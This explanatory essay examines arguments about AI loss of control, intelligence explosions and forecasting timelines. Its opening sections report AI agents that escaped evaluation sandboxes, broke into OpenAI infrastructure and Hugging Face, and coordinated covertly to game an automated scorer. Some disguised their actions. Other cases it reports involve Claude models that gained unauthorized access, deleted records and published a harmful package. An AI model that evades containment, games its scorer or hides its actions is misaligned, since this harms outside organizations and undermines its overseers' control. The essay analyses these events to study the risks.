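The most demanding version of the test considers only what existing systems have done. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off so that the results would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The report describes the actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

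Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police before it knew the source (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI came forward five days later.

Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. One of them, Greenblatt, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours and spent the following days working out how to make the automated scorer accept the cheating.

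Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra, had expected a handful of separate escapes. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate and formed teams, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them worked on the Hugging Face attack, mostly to learn more about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents disguised what they were doing, apparently as small trials.

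These findings have limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the hack, and could not confirm that it was honest. The investigators also looked mainly at July 7 to 13, although OpenAI had seen signs of unexpected behavior in May.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

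Six weeks later, Anthropic added a fourth case and withdrew that judgment because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Researchers reran parts of the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

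The harm was real but small. Booth calls the Hugging Face breach serious, with limited immediate consequences. In Anthropic's cases, one model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and another published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed before it was removed about an hour later. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar episode. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), there were 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test attempts, with no known real-world harm. All of these would be Deviations at most on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. They are also far below the level at which California and New York require companies to report an incident, which Booth gives as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property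 damage.

The incidents support some of the arguments above more than others. The Hugging Face agents cooperated even when it somewhat disadvantaged them, which supports a premise that supernumerosity needs. Anthropic's models each acted alone, so they don't support that premise. The evidence for the argument from speed is weaker than it looks. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of "tens of thousands of automated actions". If the agents took 30,000 actions over a 48-hour weekend, they took about one every six seconds, and someone would have had plenty of time to notice the attack and stop it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor its evaluation system by default, so inattention explains the delay in stopping the attack better than speed does.

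### Misaligned agents or poor security

Many security engineers see nothing new in these events. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach a shared component with network access. Horatau argues that engineers have dealt with leaky test environments for over 30 years and normally plan for a breach and limit the damage. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

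Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reach a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question a plan when the world showed it to be absurd. They think the agents did harm because they could not do this, so the incidents show the limits of AI's generality. One of Anthropic's cases seems to count against this view, because the model worked out that its target was real and stopped. But it may have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Even if Archer and Suhendra are right about the cause, an agent that can't question its plan may be harder to control than one that can.

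Cotra sees the incident as early evidence for the larger argument. Compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, it felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She told Axios that focusing on better test environments is a losing battle, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) also rejects the view he attributes to OpenAI, that the problem is mostly prosaic.

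Both sides can be right about the cause, because an escape requires both an agent that tries to get out and a barrier that fails. Suppose agents try in one run out of 100, and the barrier fails in one attempt out of 1,000. A million runs would then produce ten escapes, and halving either rate would leave five. The larger argument depends on how the two rates change as AI improves. If better agents defeat the barrier ten times as often, there will be 100 escapes unless developers make the agents less inclined to try or build a better barrier. The calculation treats each attempt as separate, but the Hugging Face agents shared what they learned.

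Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, take a position between the two camps in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree with the engineers that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they deny that 30-year-old security practice is enough. In their view, controlling capable agents is an unsolved problem that will stay manageable only if companies and governments invest in it. They want research on better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

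Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify the specific risks a rogue agent poses and build defenses against each. They say many safety researchers instead treat a rogue agent as inherently catastrophic because those researchers assume an endless list of risks would follow. Kapoor and Narayanan consider cyberattacks the urgent risk, because agents can carry them out autonomously, but think biological and military risks also need work. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment.

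The incidents did convince them that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concluded that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. They think their claim that dangerous behavior will become visible well before it can do serious harm has held up, and note that the agents were incompetent at hiding their traces.

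Cotra explains the same traces differently. She thinks the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. The next generation may still give itself away if these agents lacked skill, but it may not if they only lacked a reason to hide. We can't tell which from the investigation, because the disguised actions it found were fairly obvious and more extensive ones would have been harder to detect. Kapoor and Narayanan's practical advice holds either way, but their optimism depends on control methods keeping up with capability, so it rests partly on a forecast about capability.

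The incidents show that control can fail at present capability. Agents acted against their developers' intentions, and for hours or days nobody stopped them. Such failures therefore don't require human-level AI. The incidents don't show that a failure would be permanent or global. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) cites the finding of Bengio and colleagues that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. The July incidents are compatible with that finding, because Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

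The incidents also don't show that people could always recover. Anthropic discovered its cases only after the runs had ended, so nobody had to take control back from those models, and Cotra says the OpenAI agents were not pursuing a long-term plan. In the path she describes from July's events to a takeover, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring newer models into it. The company then gives these AIs more and more of its work, and governments and militaries come to depend on the results. Each step is a premise about what AI will be able to do or how people will respond.

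## Judging whether AI can reach and pass human ability

Cotra's path from the July incidents to a takeover depends on AI becoming much more capable. People who expect this usually make three claims: that superintelligence is possible, that AI can do the research that improves AI, and that this feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate. Good treated the last two as one when he wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion might not follow, because new ideas may become too hard to find or a bottleneck may limit the feedback. The three claims need different evidence, and some of that evidence is much better than the rest.

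### Whether superintelligence is coherent and possible

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The usual picture ranks mice, chimpanzees, people and future machines by intelligence on a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone to measure it that way. Pinker makes a similar objection. These objections have some force, since the question of whether a calculator is more intelligent than a dog has no sensible answer.

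The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, answers with a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and coauthors used the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They asked whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot air balloon has negative size if weight is the measure. Even so, a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

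The parody works because the jet is larger on almost any measure of size. Suppose Ann scores 90 in algebra and 60 in history, while Ben scores 60 and 90. Which is the better student depends on how much each subject counts. Carla, who scores 95 in both, is better than either of them however the subjects are weighted. Superintelligence would mean outperforming humans across domains, as Carla outperforms Ann and Ben in both subjects, so claims about it need a measure within each domain but no overall scale. The objection still counts against arguments that treat an uneven system as simply "smarter than us", and real AI systems are very uneven.

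The idea of AI surpassing human ability could be coherent and still be impossible to achieve. The argument that it is possible starts from the fact that brains are physical systems, so human-level intelligence can exist, and nothing suggests that evolution stopped at the highest level physics allows. The AI Futures Project adds that human talent has a long tail. The best player in a village usually loses to the best in a large city, who usually loses to the best in the world. They compare treating the current champion as the limit to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

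Narayanan and Kapoor's best counterargument concerns tasks where luck limits performance. Intelligence can't help anyone predict a fair coin more than half the time, and they think many important tasks are a little like this. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, but points out that someone making the same argument in 1980 would have put the limit at the accuracy of professional pundits, whom amateur "superforecasters" later beat.

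Both sides could be right about different tasks. There may be little room to improve on the best humans at forecasting elections, but there is plenty in mathematics and hacking. The Navier-Stokes result Alexander cites is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling at human level. So there is good reason to think AI can pass the best humans in several fields that matter for gaining power, which is all Carlsmith's argument requires. It is less certain that AI could be far ahead in every field, which is closer to what Bostrom's argument requires.

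### AI that does AI research

AI already contributes to its own development. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) mentions a small early example, in which Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut language model training time by 1 percent. Two AI companies have since published much more on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives internal data on how the company's staff use its Claude models, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures what coding agents contribute to OpenAI's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main OpenAI figures.

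| Measure | Change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, however important or trivial |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
| Anthropic researchers' estimates of their own output with AI | Median of about 4 times, March 2026 | Self-reported, and Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower |
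| OpenAI tasks of two to four hours done without help | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | OpenAI estimated both success and the time a person would need |
| OpenAI tasks of four to eight hours done without help | 13% in March 2026, 35% in October | As above |

The direction of these numbers is more informative than their size. An engineer who merges eight times as much code is not doing eight times as much research. The success rates at OpenAI also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. The rate can rise without the agents getting any better if staff learn which tasks agents do badly and stop assigning them, and it can stay flat while the agents improve if staff give them harder tasks.

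Success rates also vary by type of work. OpenAI estimated a rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. Udinmwen (2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development" in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

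Anthropic also tested its models on tasks closer to research. In one test, it gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This shows superhuman performance at a task with a fixed goal and a quick, exact score. It does not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster, because the starting code left unusual room for improvement.

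In a harder test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much of the gap they closed between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

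People still do best at choosing which problems and results matter. To test this, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's move 64 percent of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If nine out of ten of a researcher's moves were strong, these rates would mean that the model improved on about one move in four, which would make it a useful adviser but a poor replacement for the researcher.

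Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That describes recent years reasonably well, but it does not show whether the routine work would keep producing progress for long without the rare ideas.

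If AI could do all the research work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The paper puts OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and divides this by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model uses on a research task that takes a person up to eight hours. It allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction and assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

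### When feedback makes progress accelerate

Twenty million researchers would not necessarily make progress accelerate, because the problems could become harder faster than the workforce grew. Economists describe this balance with a number called r, the returns to research. Software ability here means how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can do. If each doubling of cumulative research effort produces r doublings of software ability, two things happen whenever ability doubles:

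1. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did.
2. AI is doing the research, so twice the ability means twice as much effort per month.

The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. For r = 2 this is about 0.71, so each doubling takes 29 percent less time. For r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so each takes 35 percent more. At r = 1 the two effects cancel out and doublings arrive at a steady rate. If the first doubling takes a year, the first five take the following number of months:

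| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |
| r = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| r = 0.7 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 39 | 119 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more effort than the one before, but the workforce grows by 100 percent. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 169 percent more effort, so the workforce can't keep up.

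The research group Forethought uses human population as an example of r above 1. More people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. Growing from 200 million to 400 million took about 1,100 years, the next doubling took 660, and the doubling that ended in 2000 took 40. Population growth has since slowed, which shows that r doesn't have to stay above 1. It can't stay there forever in AI either. If r stayed at 2, the pattern in the table above would produce infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years, and computers would reach physical limits long before that.

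### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad questions whether growth like this is plausible. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that Chalmers and Bostrom assume kinds of growth that the evidence does not support.

Chan and colleagues accept that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has long needed more and more researchers. But those fields had to hire the extra researchers, while progress in AI software could supply them automatically. An industry that slows down with a fixed workforce might therefore speed up if its own product did the research.

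Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, expressed a similar objection mathematically. Bostrom had defined the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall pointed out that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, so a system gains the same amount each year. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1 and Benthall's alternative to r = 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Benthall says this does not decisively refute an explosion, but it shows that the conclusion depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows, which has to be measured.

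Chan and colleagues cite later work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. These are above the threshold, but the 90 percent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third area is clearly above it. Under the first interval, each doubling could take anywhere from 30 percent less time than the last to 30 percent more. Only the second interval includes Benthall's 0.5.

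Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that, after full automation, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. For the same average r, about 1.39, the formula above gives 82 percent, and the tenfold rise would take about 23 months. The results differ because the formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while the averages that Chan and colleagues use imply about 2.6 times as fast. The 2.6 figure seems optimistic, since large teams often duplicate each other's work, and Whitfill and Wu assume that extra researchers help at most in proportion to their number. The difference of about six months matters much less than whether r is above 1.

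Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make the true r lower. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it higher. Ho and Whitfill also counted researchers using the names on papers, and it is hard to say who belongs to a field.

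Thorstad's complaint about growth assumptions therefore still applies in a weaker form. Chalmers' proportionality thesis is roughly the assumption that r stays at 1 or above until superintelligence. The new estimates support such values for AI software so far, but they are very uncertain and provide little evidence about whether r would stay that high once AI was far beyond human researchers.

### Bottlenecks

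Even with high returns to research, progress could stall for lack of something that AI researchers can't supply, and the main candidate is the chips needed to run experiments. A bakery would face a similar limit if it hired a thousand extra bakers but bought no more ovens. Output may still rise if the bakers can improve the bread by thinking harder about each recipe. But if they have to test every recipe, most of them will be waiting for an oven.

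Whitfill and Wu tried to find out how easily AI companies can substitute between researchers and computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If one input easily replaces the other, companies should shift heavily toward whichever has become cheaper. In their basic model, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing led companies to use about 2.6 percent more computing per researcher. That suggests the two are good substitutes, so more AI researchers could partly make up for a lack of chips.

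Their second model counts experiments on the scale of the largest current AI models, and these experiments have become more expensive as AI models have grown. The estimate from this second model was −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

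So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs experiments at full scale. The data are also thin, with 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments. If the true ratio stayed constant, assuming the wrong one would do little harm, but if it changed over the years, the estimates could be badly distorted.

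AI companies may be able to avoid the problem by learning more from small experiments. Researchers already predict how large models will perform by extrapolating from much smaller ones, and better methods might reduce the need for full-scale tests. The stock of chips can also grow. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. But building chip factories and data centers takes years, so adding chips is slower than improving software.

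Time could also be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, so further acceleration would need improvements that did not require a new run. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. A perfect agent, which always picked the best available hypothesis, needed about 9 units of time when each test took one unit and 902 when each took 100. Luuk assumes that intelligence affects only which test comes next, not how long a test takes or how much an agent learns from it. This assumption makes the bottleneck look stronger, though it is fair for something like waiting to see whether a drug causes cancer. AI research happens mostly inside computers,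 where tests can be quick, and Luuk agrees that the limit is weaker there.

Tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If people still have to do 10 percent of the work at their old pace, research can speed up at most tenfold, even if AI does the other 90 percent instantly. If people do 2 percent, the limit is fiftyfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the same idea into a growth model by separating efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more AI research, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. When running more copies of a system that can't judge whether a result matters eventually stops helping, improving its judgment will still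 help.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could already accelerate by itself, without any growth in human staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Raising the index by one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same ability with less training computation.
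2. Efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so 15 percent more efficiency has taken about 15 percent more effort.
3. To keep the pace from falling, each point must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each improvement supplies only about three fifths of what the next one requires, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. They think the figure has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

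This is the most useful single estimate available, but it depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper lists estimates of yearly efficiency growth from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If tenfold were right and the other inputs stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be past it. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Much of the data that could settle the matter is private, such as how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

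Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that affect the rest of the economy. AI could keep improving at the work that improves AI while staying mediocre at running a company or conducting diplomacy. Progress might also come in spurts. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and then the parts that AI can't improve will hold back the rest. Rapid progress on coding benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that every other ability is accelerating too.

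### Large speed-ups without an explosion

A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of very fast progress. Suppose r is 0.7 and software ability doubles every year when people do the research. Then a company automates the work and gets ten times as much research effort at once. The next doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Each doubling after that takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take 1.6, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9 months. Five doublings fit into the first year, so ability rises 32-fold. It takes about eight doublings, and nearly three years, before the pace falls back to one doubling a year.

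This example assumes that ten times the effort produces results ten times as fast, which the bottlenecks above make doubtful. If the speed-up were threefold, the first year would bring a little over two doublings instead of five. That is still twice the old pace, even without an explosion. Conversely, progress could start slowly even with r above 1 if the first doubling took many years.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines an explosion as software progress that keeps accelerating while the amount of hardware stays constant. A companion paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimates the size of the effect. It rates an initial speed-up of more than threefold as likely, and ten years of AI progress in one year as plausible but unlikely. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either enormous further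 efficiency gains or a new approach to AI.

The size of the burst may matter more for loss of control than whether r is above 1. If people need two years to find and fix a dangerous flaw, a 32-fold gain within one year could mean the fix comes too late, even if progress slowed afterward. An argument that depends on AI passing human ability quickly can therefore still hold if the intelligence explosion argument fails, as long as full automation is possible and the gap AI has to cross is not too large.

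### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about self-improvement are misdirected, because the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it. They therefore think that even arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods would not change the world equally fast. They also say that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence is only one contributor to it.

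Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence that AI is deployed slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took over two decades because it wasn't safe to let them learn by crashing millions of times. They expect the same limits wherever learning requires experiments on people, as in drug testing and economic policy.

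The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The project also notes that a teenager can learn to drive passably in 10 or 20 hours. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades because past AI learned inefficiently from data, and that future systems may learn faster.

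The example of the teenager is weaker than it looks, because teenagers already have more than a decade of experience of roads, objects and other people. Better learning also can't shorten every wait. Anthropic expects self-improvement to matter a great deal but concedes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Narayanan and Kapoor note that although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. People can also use AI without yet handing over any control, as when a doctor asks a chatbot for a second opinion.

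These bottlenecks protect the economy from sudden change more than they protect an AI company from its own systems. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and militaries, and the companies can use a new model internally the day it is ready. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released as a product or approved for use by an institution such as a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted that they underestimated the danger during development and testing.

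Outside limits can also affect attack and defense differently. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one at a time. Physical bottlenecks would therefore slow the defense more than the attack. In computer security, where both sides work in software, AI might help defenders keep up, as long as their organizations install the fixes.

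The two sides disagree less about self-improvement than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but says that a continuous curve can still be dangerously steep. Calling the change gradual therefore doesn't settle the question without an estimate of how many months it would take.

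They differ more over what would keep a very capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on controls such as auditing, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. The AI Futures Project thinks such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level and might work indefinitely if it stayed there. It says that using them against something much more capable would be like using a good password against a national intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still check whether their employees are loyal. The password comparison is persuasive if AI becomes that capable in the skills that matter for escaping control, such as hacking and deception, even if it never learns to predict an election.

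## Judging when it might happen

Someone can accept that AI could become this capable without knowing when it will. People who estimate dates use four main kinds of evidence. Extrapolating a trend works well over a year or two, provided that its causes persist and it measures the right skill. Surveys show the range of opinion among AI researchers, including the many who never publish a forecast, but people who know how to build AI may not be good at predicting its progress. Practiced forecasters have track records that anyone can check, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Structural models simulate how computing power, research effort and AI ability affect one another. They can represent progress speeding up once AI does the research, which a simple extrapolation can't, but they require the most guesswork.

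### Time horizons

The most cited trend comes from METR, which times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only a few minutes itself.

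In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It finds that time horizons are doubling about every 110 days. That is faster than in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which gave doubling times of about 210 days over the longer history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

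Suppose we want to know when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a year, which is about 2,000 working hours:

1. 2,000 ÷ 27 is about 74, so the time horizon has to grow 74-fold.
2. 74 is about 2^6.2, so this takes 6.2 doublings.
3. 6.2 × 3.6 months is about 22 months, so the date is autumn 2028.

This date depends far more on the doubling time than on the 27-hour figure. If time horizons went back to doubling every 210 days, the same growth would take about 43 months and end in mid-2030. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would shift the date by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months.

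The same reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version. It could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks. Those people would have finished faster, making the hard tasks look easier than they are.

### What the trend leaves out

A 2,000-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could do an employee's job for a year, because most jobs include work that nobody can score automatically. METR has begun testing models on some of this work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the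 bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But two ratings on a rough scale are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

A plausible reason for the difference is that AI companies have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check success quickly. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

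Mathematics shows how far AI can get when answers are checkable. By October 2026, AI had solved Navier-Stokes and hundreds of other open problems (Benjamin Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so the models can't have memorized them. These results show expert-level ability or better in mathematics, but they are weak evidence about fields such as diplomacy, where nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right.

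Reliability is another gap. An agent that fails half the time is useful only if someone can easily catch the failures. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success at each step completes the project about 11 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent chance completes it about 0.1 percent of the time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google about AI agents doing real work for their staff with estimates that extend METR's trend. At 80 percent success, the trend-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less.

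If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the forecast by only about 18 months, the time that five doublings take at the current pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that continues, a date based on METR's trend could be wrong by many years. But five months is a short period, and staff may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies.

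The trend also provides little evidence about work outside software. *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI news site Transformer, observes that people share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the chart is about software engineering. How much this matters depends on the argument for loss of control. The trend is quite informative about failures like the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were doing software tasks with an automated scorer, which is very close to what METR measures. It is a poor guide for judging the gradual disempowerment argument, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work.

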